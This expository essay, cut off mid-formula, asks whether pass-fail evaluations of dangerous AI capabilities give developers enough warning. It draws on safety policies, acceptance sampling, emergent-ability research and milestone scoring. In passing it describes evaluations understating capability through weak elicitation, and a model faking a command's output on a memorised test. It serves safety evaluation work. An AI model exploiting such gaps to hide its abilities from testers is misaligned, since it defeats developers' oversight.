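# Can pass-fail acceptance tests warn before AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds?

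## Capability thresholds, acceptance tests and the need for lead time

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which severe harm becomes possible unless new safeguards are in place. The companies that build the most advanced AI models set these thresholds in their safety policies and test whether new models have reached them. Many of these tests are pass-fail. Critics say these tests detect a dangerous ability only once a model has it, when it is too late to prepare. They say developers should instead measure progress by degrees and project it forward. Others think pass-fail tests can give good warning if developers choose them well and run them at the right time.

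### What developers promise at a threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, illustrates a capability threshold with a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The brief compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A regulator could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better methods let developers build capable models with less computing power. A regulator could also set a threshold for risk, as aviation regulators do with a tolerable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks the data that makes this possible in aviation. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and the most common choice.

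Companies word their own thresholds more carefully. The biological one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. For models at that level the company promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, continual attempts to break those filters, and protection for the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can strip out its training to refuse.)

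The same policy has a threshold for automated AI research because every other dangerous ability could arrive much sooner if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. Doubling the pace means making two ordinary years' progress in one. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. A developer that made an 81-fold gain in a single year would have doubled the pace.

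The promise attached to a threshold has an if-then form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, has this general formula: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development when Y is not ready. People who disagree about the future can still agree on this. Someone who expects AI to be helping with weapons within a year or two gets safeguards within a year or two, while someone who thinks it will never happen gives up little beyond the cost of the tests. Models that lack the capability escape the restrictions. There is also a benefit for planning, since a company that expects capability X in some number of years can work backwards and decide whom to hire now. (That last benefit already assumes that somebody can see the threshold coming.)

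Capability thresholds spread quickly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

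The promise has also weakened in places. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it made its full list of the safeguards required at each threshold a recommendation for the whole industry, and committed itself to a more modest set of plans. It argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may simply take the lead.

### Acceptance tests, and what it means to pass one

Engineers use acceptance tests when a product changes hands. A contract for a pressure vessel might require it to hold one and a half times its working pressure for thirty minutes without leaking. Both sides know this criterion before the vessel is built. An inspector fills the finished vessel with water, raises the pressure and watches the gauge, and the buyer then accepts the vessel or sends it back. A vessel that would burst just above the test pressure gets the same certificate as one that would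 hold at twice that pressure. This is enough for the buyer, who asked only whether the vessel meets the contract.

An acceptance test compares a system with a fixed criterion and returns only pass or fail. Many tests for dangerous capabilities work the same way. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider an official who fears that software developers at power plants or waterworks could use an AI system to attack their employers. Their criterion is that the system can write code that spreads through the internal network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They want experts to agree on that figure while designing the test, because disagreement about the threshold does much more harm once the results are in.

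The word "pass" is ambiguous here. In many cyber tests, a model passes by finding a "flag", a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by breaking into something. A model that finds the flag therefore succeeds at the exercise but fails the safety check. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model counts as acceptable for release when the assessment shows that it has reached none of the listed capability levels. To avoid confusion, "alarm" will mean a result that indicates the tested capability is present. A test with any other result will be called "silent".

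(Some AI tests keep the ordinary meaning of "pass". METR's comparison includes a rule from the developer xAI that a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before the company deploys it. That is an acceptance test of a finished product with its safeguards on. It shows whether the system refuses, and leaves open whether the model underneath knows the answers.)

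The change of meaning also affects incentives. The maker of a pressure vessel wants it to hold and will present it in the best possible condition. A developer testing for a dangerous capability is usually happier to find nothing, and a weak test makes that result easy to get. A model that seems incapable may succeed with different prompting, further training or better tools. Drawing out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation, and without enough of it, a negative result is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file and wrote out both a command and its correct output without running anything. It had evidently seen the puzzle in training, so its success was poor evidence of skill.

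An inspector can also test a pressure vessel against exactly what the contract specifies, whereas nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help people make and release a biological weapon. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the ideal experiment would give determined people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since no one may run this experiment, testers use substitutes such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, far more often, sets of questions. The criterion in the test is therefore a proxy for the threshold in the policy, and somebody has to judge how the two relate. Companies find this hard. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.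 In that respect its practice falls short of a true acceptance test, in which the criterion is set before testing.

### Lead time and response time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment a model crosses the capability threshold. Response time is the time people need after the alarm to put safeguards in place. With *L* for lead time and *R* for response time, the standard for everything that follows is

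*L* ≥ *R*

and a test that does not meet it has detected something without giving a warning. Suppose an alarm sounds in March, a model crosses the threshold in September, and the safeguards take nine months. Lead time is six months, so there are three months of exposure. Lead time can also be negative, if a model crossed the threshold in January and the test caught it in March. And because *R* differs from one safeguard to another, the same alarm may come early enough for a filter and years too late for something harder.

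Lead time matters most for the dangers that one developer cannot postpone by pausing. The if-then form lets a developer hold a model back until the safeguards are ready. If the developer is able and willing to wait, even an alarm that comes just as the model crosses the threshold keeps the public safe from that developer's product. But the weights exist as soon as training ends, and a thief can steal them from an unreleased model. A model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, before any release. Other developers may also reach the same level in the meantime and not wait.

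No one has a good general figure for response time, but there is evidence about its parts, such as the time needed to build filters against misuse. Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had to develop new classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to meet its own standard for biological and chemical risks. It published the policy in September 2023 and switched the safeguards on in May 2025. Those twenty months are only a rough measure of response time, because they did not begin with a warning, but they suggest that a few weeks would not have been enough to start from nothing. Extending an existing filter to a new model is much quicker.

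Securing the weights can take longer. Keeping out opportunistic thieves is feasible, but the strictest security standard drawn up by the research institute RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND described meeting that standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. If a threshold requires that standard, the response time includes research that might not succeed.

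Governments also need notice to make rules or to coordinate developers who would not otherwise act together. After two and a half years, Anthropic judged that government action on AI safety had moved slowly. Some protections are outside the developer's control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, includes hardening society, for instance by using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them, but the infrastructure's owners have to install the patches.

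The lead time must also cover confirming that the alarm is real and designing the safeguards, both of which are easy to overlook. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models gave real help with biology, and found that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Google says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level, because it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This is reasonable, but it leaves some of the design work until after the alarm.

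### Is it here, how far off is it, and when will it come?

Discussions of these tests often conflate three questions: whether a capability is present now, how far off it is, and when it will arrive. Even the Carnegie primer combines the first two when it asks how anyone would know that a model is "near or at" the danger point.

Whether a model has a dangerous capability now is a yes-or-no question. How far away the capability is must be measured on a scale of ability, and it takes work to build a scale that means the same thing across different tests. Predicting when it will arrive requires both that distance and the rate of progress. If a model scores 60 on a test, the danger begins at 80, and new models gain 10 points a year, there are two years left. If the pace doubles, the same 20-point gap closes in one year. Shah and colleagues rely on this distinction between distance and time. They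 assume that AI ability will not leap when computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they assume nothing about how fast it advances in calendar time, because AI might speed up the research itself.

On 9 November 2026, in the documentation for its newest released model, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automated AI research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true. The documentation covered what one model could do at the time, while the filing covered where the company's research was heading.

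Critics argue that an acceptance test set at the capability threshold shows only whether a model has the capability now. The result is the same however close the model is to the threshold, and it changes only once the model has crossed. Lead time is then zero at best, and hardly any safeguard can take effect instantly. A graded measure, meaning a score that can rise before a model has fully mastered the task, would let developers track its progress toward the threshold and extrapolate. Gekker and colleagues make a similar but milder criticism, listing pass-fail scoring among the common pitfalls of safety testing because it does not suit every decision.

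Defenders of pass-fail tests have three replies. A developer can set the test's threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model crosses it before becoming dangerous. The developer can test for a precursor skill, a lesser ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one. Or it can re-test so often that a model can improve only a little between tests.

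## What a pass-fail result reveals about distance from a threshold

### Why an alarm at the threshold comes too late

According to critics, an alarm set at the threshold gives zero lead time at best, and only if someone happens to be testing at the moment of the crossing. Developers test at intervals, and if a company tests every six months and the crossing is equally likely to come at any time between tests, the alarm is three months late on average and six months late at worst. A more accurate test would not give advance warning, because even a perfect one only brings the lead time up to zero.

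Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and imagine a set of tests, each aimed at one level of it. An AI system never triggers a test above its own level, so there are no false alarms, but the tests below its level can miss what it can do. Let *T* be the threshold, *y* the level that AI systems have reached, and *k* the sensitivity of the tests, which is constant in the simplest case. The chance that the tests have detected the crossing is zero while *y* is below *T*, and after that it is

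*P* = 1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

The zero follows from ruling out false alarms, so it restates the critics' point without proving it. The rest of the formula adds that the chance of detection depends on how far past the threshold AI systems have already gone. In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and ability rises by one level per time step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive detect it one and a half steps late on average and have nearly a 10% chance of missing it. If the evaluators also have few tests for anything above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

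A pass-fail test could give advance warning if developers set its alarm below the dangerous threshold or attach it to a precursor skill. Otherwise, any warning would have to come from the earlier results that did not trigger the alarm.

### Three silent results and the scores behind them

A run of identical pass-fail results shows no trend to extrapolate. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and tests each on 100 tasks, with an alarm set at 50% success. Three models in a row succeed on 5%, 12% and 27% of the tasks, and none triggers the alarm. The pass-fail record would be the same if all three had scored zero, if all three had scored 49%, or if the scores had fallen from 27% to 5%.

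The scores do have a slope, but percentages are awkward to project because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. Progress that is steady in the middle of the range therefore looks slow near either end. Statisticians often avoid this problem by using log-odds. If *p* is the success rate, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), or successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, lower scores have negative log-odds, and the scale has no limit in either direction. Each equal step up the scale multiplies the odds by the same factor.

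| Model | Score | Odds | Log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | −2.94 | silent |
| 2 | 12% | 0.14 | −1.99 | silent |
| 3 | 27% | 0.37 | −0.99 | silent |
| 4 (projected) | about 50% | 0.98 | −0.02 | borderline |

The two steps, 0.95 and 1.00, are nearly equal, and one more of about that size takes the fourth model to roughly 50%, the alarm level. A developer that looked at the scores would know this when it tested the third model, about six months before a developer that looked only at pass-fail verdicts would find out by testing the fourth.

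This projection is fragile. Someone who added the last gain of 15 percentage points, instead of projecting in log-odds, would expect 42% and might relax. Three data points are too few to show which scale is right. Even if log-odds really do rise in a straight line, chance in which tasks are drawn leaves a 95% range of about 29% to 70% for the projected score with 100 tasks per model, and about 43% to 56% with 1,000. Still, it is useful to know six months early that the next model may well reach the alarm level, and the pass-fail verdicts don't show this.

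Every task in this example was pass-fail. The model either found the hidden flag or did not, and the score of 27% is the share of successes. So the critics don't object to pass-fail tasks themselves. Information is lost when somebody turns the score into a verdict and reports only the verdict. Each test in Bova and colleagues' model is also pass-fail, yet the highest level at which one succeeds gives a running estimate of danger. In their example, that estimate is too low by about half a level with sensitive tests and by about two levels with weak ones. The estimate is badly wrong when evaluators put nearly all their effort into tests above the threshold, because they then have little idea how capable the systems are until after the threshold is crossed.

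A developer that has already run 100 tasks can recover the information lost in a pass-fail result without further testing, by keeping the score. This does not work if there is only one task, or if all the tasks are so hard that every model scores zero until shortly before one crosses the threshold. In those cases, testers need to give partial credit within a task, for instance for the steps that a model completes.

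Scoring at a single cut-off can reverse a finding. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared how well more and less capable AI models forecast events in simulated worlds. On yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better (a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy). On matching questions that asked for a range of values and were scored over the whole range, they did worse at long horizons (−0.42). Because the two kinds of question differed in form, the paper also rescored the range forecasts at one cut-off, and the correlation became positive again (+0.50). The mistakes were mostly about extreme high values, which a score at one cut-off misses. The study measured forecasting skill, not dangerous abilities, but reducing any spread of results to one cut-off carries the same risk.

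### What no successes in ten attempts can rule out

Tests of difficult feats often end with no successes at all. It is tempting to read this as an ability of zero, but the number of attempts limits what it can show. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

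*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. Medicine has a shortcut for the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons who had seen no instance of a complication in *n* operations to take 3/*n* as the maximum risk, provided *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication should still allow for a rate of up to 5%.

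This matters for criteria like the one Gekker and colleagues proposed, where the alarm is a cyber attack that works in 10% of attempts. A model exactly at that level has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 29 straight failures to exclude a 10% success rate with 95% confidence. Weapons inspectors face the same difficulty. A pamphlet from MICOM, the US Army's missile command, tabulates the risks of accepting a batch whenever a sample contains no defects. With a sample of 11, a batch in which 18.8% of the items are defective has a 10% chance of being accepted. With a sample of 125, a batch with 1.73% defective items has that same chance.

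An upper bound of 26% does not mean that 26% is likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that using such bounds to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends combining the result with everything else that is known. If the previous model could barely write a working program, about ten failures in ten attempts at a sophisticated attack would be expected, and the true rate is probably far below 26%. But if the previous model succeeded in 27% of attempts, ten failures by its successor suggest that something is wrong with the test. Earlier models' scores are the obvious source of this knowledge, but a developer that kept only the pass-fail verdicts no longer has them.

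A larger problem, which no number of attempts will fix, is that the calculation covers only further attempts with the same prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that for this reason tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has at most that level. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a test of exploiting buffer overflows (bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it). It first exploited 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A developer relying on the original result would have been just as wrong with a graded score as with a pass-fail verdict, so graded measures need good elicitation as much as pass-fail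 tests do.

### What factory inspectors lose by counting

Manufacturers have known about this trade-off for a long time. An inspector deciding whether to accept a batch can classify each sampled item as good or bad (inspection by attributes) or measure how far each item is from the limit (inspection by variables). The international standard for inspection by variables (ISO, 1989) lists the advantages of both methods, including that measuring shows how good the product is and gives "earlier warning" if quality is slipping.

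The standard gives the example of a device that may run no hotter than 60 °C. An inspector measures ten devices from a batch of 100 and gets readings between 49 and 59, with an average of 54.9 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.41. The inspector subtracts the average from the limit, divides by the standard deviation, and accepts the batch if the result is at least 1.41. Here the result is 1.49, so the batch narrowly passes. If all ten devices had run 0.3 degrees hotter, the hottest would have reached 59.3 °C, still within the limit, but the result would have dropped to 1.406 and the inspector would have rejected the batch. An inspector who only counted failures would have found none in either case. ISO acknowledges that people may at first find it difficult to accept a rejection when no item in the sample is faulty.

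Measuring also takes far fewer items than counting defective ones. *Variables Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, calculates the sample size an inspector needs to accept 95% of batches with 1% defective items but only 10% of batches with 4.6%. Counting takes 172 items, while measuring takes 63, or 21 if the inspector already knows the standard deviation. In another of the chapter's examples, counting takes 50 items and measuring takes 27 or 12. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, a handful of measurements can replace hundreds of good-or-bad records in experiments that compare a new process with an old one.

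How much is lost by cutting a measurement in two depends on where the cut falls. For measurements that follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a known standard deviation, the share of information about the average that survives is

φ(*z*)² / [Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))]

where *z* is the distance from the average to the limit in standard deviations, φ is the height of the bell curve at that point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With the limit right at the average, 100 good-or-bad records are worth about 64 measurements. With the limit two standard deviations away they are worth 13, and at three standard deviations only one or two. (The ratio of 172 to 21 in the textbook is about what one would expect with a limit roughly two standard deviations out.) The cut is most wasteful when the limit is far away, because nearly every item then gives the same answer. For anybody who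 wants advance notice of a threshold, this is the worst place for it to be wasteful.

A pass-fail verdict on an AI model gives even less information than a count. The inspector with 172 items knows whether zero, two or four were faulty, much as a tester knows how many tasks a model completed. The verdict, like the decision to accept or reject the whole batch, leaves out that number.

*Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, says that measuring shows how close a process is to its limit but is generally more expensive, takes more skill, and needs a separate plan for each characteristic. The usual plans also assume a normal distribution. *MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, tells inspectors not to use measurement "indiscriminately" and to go back to counting when they lack evidence for that assumption. The current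 edition of the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2022), has the same requirement and includes procedures for uncertain measurements. An AI developer who extrapolates scores makes similar assumptions about the shape of the curve and about the score measuring the right thing. If those assumptions are wrong, the extra information may be illusory, and a plain count with no forecast would be safer.

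### Whether acceptance tests were ever meant to forecast

One fair objection is that acceptance tests were never meant to measure distance from a threshold. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards agency NIST, traces the method to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Firing every bullet would have left none to ship, so inspectors fired a sample and used the results to decide on the whole batch. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the quality of the lot". A pass-fail rule is also easier to understand and agree on, as ISO notes, which helps when a company publicly promises what it will do at a threshold.

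This defense is good enough for some decisions, especially when a developer can hold a model back. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a sufficiently thorough test before release could guard against misuse by customers, even after a sudden jump in ability. They do not think such a test works for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because training it could already be dangerous.

Manufacturers do not use acceptance tests to watch for trends. NIST calls sampling plans "one-shot deals" and contrasts them with quality control, which follows a process over the long run. According to *Variables Sampling Plans*, Ford required its suppliers in 1980 to prove that their processes were stable and their defect rates tolerable. Once they had, Ford did not need to inspect incoming parts. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because they are trying to make each model more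 capable than the last.

The defense of pass-fail tests is weakest where safety policies use them to decide about models that do not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked at the time. To judge future models, evaluators tested existing ones for precursor skills, and if none appeared, the developer could keep scaling up until the next test. This makes sense only if models will not reach the dangerous capability before then, and a pass-fail result does not show how close they are. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research explicitly requires a forecast, since an *expected* doubling of the pace of progress can be enough to meet it.

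So the defense is accurate about the tests but not about how developers have used them. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken". They are no more confident in graded forecasts, which had no track record in 2024, and they doubt there will be enough generations of AI to establish one before AI becomes dangerous.

Developers may know more about a model's distance from a threshold than their pass-fail verdicts show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 0% on whether it defines its thresholds in numbers. The company had explained that no fixed set of metrics would be sufficient with current tests, so its experts weigh the evidence and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Those experts can see a test score rise from 12% to 27% and start preparing. The review recommended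 that the company publish the tests and working thresholds it actually uses, even if the thresholds are only cautious estimates. Until it does, a government or a power company that also needs time to prepare can see only the verdict.

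## How graded scores reveal progress before a task is completed

On a long task, where one mistake can ruin the result, several generations of models may improve and still score zero on a pass-fail test, so developers can't use the score to track their progress. The success rate then climbs so fast that the ability seems to appear without warning. Partial credit can reveal the earlier progress, though testers have found it hard to build a partial score they can trust.

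### Why steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

Suppose a simulated cyber attack takes 32 steps, like one that the UK AI Security Institute uses, and a single failure ends the attempt. Let *p* be the chance that a model gets any one step right. The chance that it gets the first two right is *p* × *p*, and the chance that it completes all *n* steps is

*P* = *p*^*n*

This assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. The number of steps done before the first failure behaves differently. A model completes at least *i* steps with probability *p*^*i*, and adding these probabilities up gives the average:

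*S* = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n* = *p*(1 − *p*^*n*)/(1 − *p*)

| Reliability per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23 |

The error rate per step roughly halves from each row to the next (20%, 10%, 5%, 2%), which is steady progress. But someone who ran each model ten times and counted only completed attacks would almost certainly see none from the first model, and would have about a 70% chance of seeing none from the second. The average number of steps completed would probably show the improvement even with so few runs. A tester can also estimate *p* directly, by dividing the steps that succeeded by the steps attempted, and then work out how reliable a model must be at each step to complete half its attacks, which is 97.9% for a 32-step attack.

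The independence assumption hides, among other things, that real steps differ in difficulty. If a model always completes 31 of the steps but completes the remaining one only 3.4% of the time, it finishes the attack about as often as the model in the second row. But if the hard step is the twentieth, the average is about 19 steps instead of 9. The average will stay there across successive models until one masters that step, and then it will jump without any gradual warning.

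Failures can also share a cause. If a model either understands the target network or does not, its steps succeed or fail together. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time could then complete the attack in as many as 90% of runs, rather than 3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step version of this example. The formula also treats the first mistake as final. If a model with a reliability of 0.80 learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, its effective reliability rises to 0.96, provided the second try is as good as the first. This one new skill can therefore produce a real jump in its completion rate, from 0.1% to 27%.

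### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers began arguing about such jumps in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted published scores from several families of language models against the computation used to train them. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in computation, then did sharply better at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but needed about 10²³. On a test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

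A run of failures is easy to misread. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, which beat chance without the significant architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

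Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six of the tasks, they measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer and found that it rose even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought all-or-nothing scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category, and the smoother measure did not show at what model size a jump would occur.

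A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the scoring explanation precise in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability *p*^*n*. If the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, the score for long answers therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not really independent, but the resulting curves looked much like the published ones.

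"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares two ways of scoring four GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the models improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even on the all-or-nothing score.

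Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most other models, so they turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the reported jumps there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives credit only if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about picking categories, because a model's confidence in the right option can rise a long way before that option comes first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also deliberately made small image networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting only images reproduced to within a chosen error, although the networks' errors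 fell smoothly with size.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all of them were illusions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two large multiple-choice benchmarks. It found that accuracy began to improve only once a model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, and that the same was true of two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring and uses continuous measures of what happens inside small models, but still reports discontinuous behavior.

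A model of a given size may gain an ability in some training runs but not others, depending on its random starting point. If larger models gain it more often, the average over many runs can rise smoothly with size even though each run either produces the ability or does not. This average would be of little help to a developer that can afford to train its largest model only once. The developer might learn from it that the ability was becoming more likely, but someone would first have to train and test many smaller models.

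Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found that most reported jumps in score are no bigger than 50 percentage points. In only a few cases did a family of models go from chance to above 90% in one step, including GPT-3 on math word problems and GPT-4 on a task whose creators had chosen it to trip up language models. In these two cases, the larger model had used at least about ten times as much computing power as the smaller one, so scores may have risen gradually in between without anyone measuring them.

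Shah and colleagues also make a good objection to the smooth measures. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may find a smooth alternative only after they have seen the jump. This matters for dangerous tasks, since an attack that fails at step 31 may do no damage at all. The jump in harm can therefore be real even when the underlying skill improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a jump need not come as a surprise, but only if somebody picks the right graded score beforehand. (The argument isn't over, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.)

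### Milestones and the help a model needs

Shah and colleagues write that tests for dangerous capabilities should ideally capture "gradual improvements across scales" instead of returning only pass or fail. Their example is a method that Phuong and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2024. Testers divide a task into milestones that a model must reach in order. They start the model at each milestone in turn, as though it had already done everything before, and record how often it reaches the next. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

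*P* = *P*(first) × *P*(second, given the first) × … × *P*(last, given all before)

Unlike *p*^*n*, this allows each stage to have its own difficulty. It also needs far fewer runs. If a model passes each of four stages 20% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 625 attempts on average, so a tester who counted only full completions might see no successes for weeks. Ten runs at each stage would produce about eight successes in total and show which stage most limits the model.

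But the estimate can be too low. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and math problems. They used 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The actual rate was within the estimate's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks when a complete run counted as a success only if the model reached every milestone in order. It was outside the margin on seven of the ten when only the final answer counted, as it usually would in real life, because models had found routes that skipped milestones or took them in a different order. These tasks were highly sequential, which should have favored the method.

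This error makes a safety test underestimate the danger. More capable models are probably better at finding other routes, so the underestimate may grow as the danger increases, and the test would then also understate the trend from model to model.

When a model fails every run of a test, the risk that it will eventually succeed depends on whether it keeps its progress after a mistake. Phuong and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, ten times per milestone, and every run failed. From this they calculated that a model would complete the task in fewer than 1 in 2,700 complete attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same ten failures per milestone to calculate how many tries a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone separately. The result is at least 169 tries (at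 97.5% confidence) if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has reached.

The gap is so large because a model that loses its work must succeed four times in a row, while one that saves its work can collect the four successes one at a time. For small success rates, the chance of finishing within *B* tries is about *Bp*⁴ in the first case and (*Bp*)⁴/24 in the second. Doubling the number of tries doubles that chance in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Both figures also depend on the assumptions that the testers' prepared starting points are no harder than the situations a model would reach on its own, and that failures do not share a hidden cause.

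Some tasks are too hard even with milestones, so Phuong and colleagues also tried to measure how much help a model needs. At each step, the model proposes several next moves, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, this counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, and the estimated probability that the model would have made a suitable move by itself is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Picking the first suggestion gives a probability of 1/2, and picking the third gives 1/12. Multiplying these probabilities across all the moves gives an estimate of the probability that the model would complete the task by itself.

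A model that needs no help still gets only 1/2 for each move. If the expert accepts its first suggestion ten times in a row, the estimated success rate is about 1 in 1,000, even though the model might have completed the task every time. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and bore little relation to the actual success rates. The amount of help might still be useful for comparing one model with its successor, since models should need less help as they improve, but they did not test that. The method is also slow because an expert must read many suggestions at every step.

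### Very large numbers of attempts

Another way to get a score above zero is to let the model try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt a problem until it had succeeded once or twice or had made about 100,000 attempts, then divided the successes by the attempts. As the previous section showed, ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, whereas 100,000 failures rule out anything above about 0.003%. Each attempt is still pass-fail, so the score measures how often the model completes the task, which is what testers care about.

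To project this score, Hu and colleagues used a formula closely related to *p*^*n*. If the error on each token of the answer shrinks as a power of the model's size *N*, the success rate should follow

*P* = exp(−*cN*^(−*α*))

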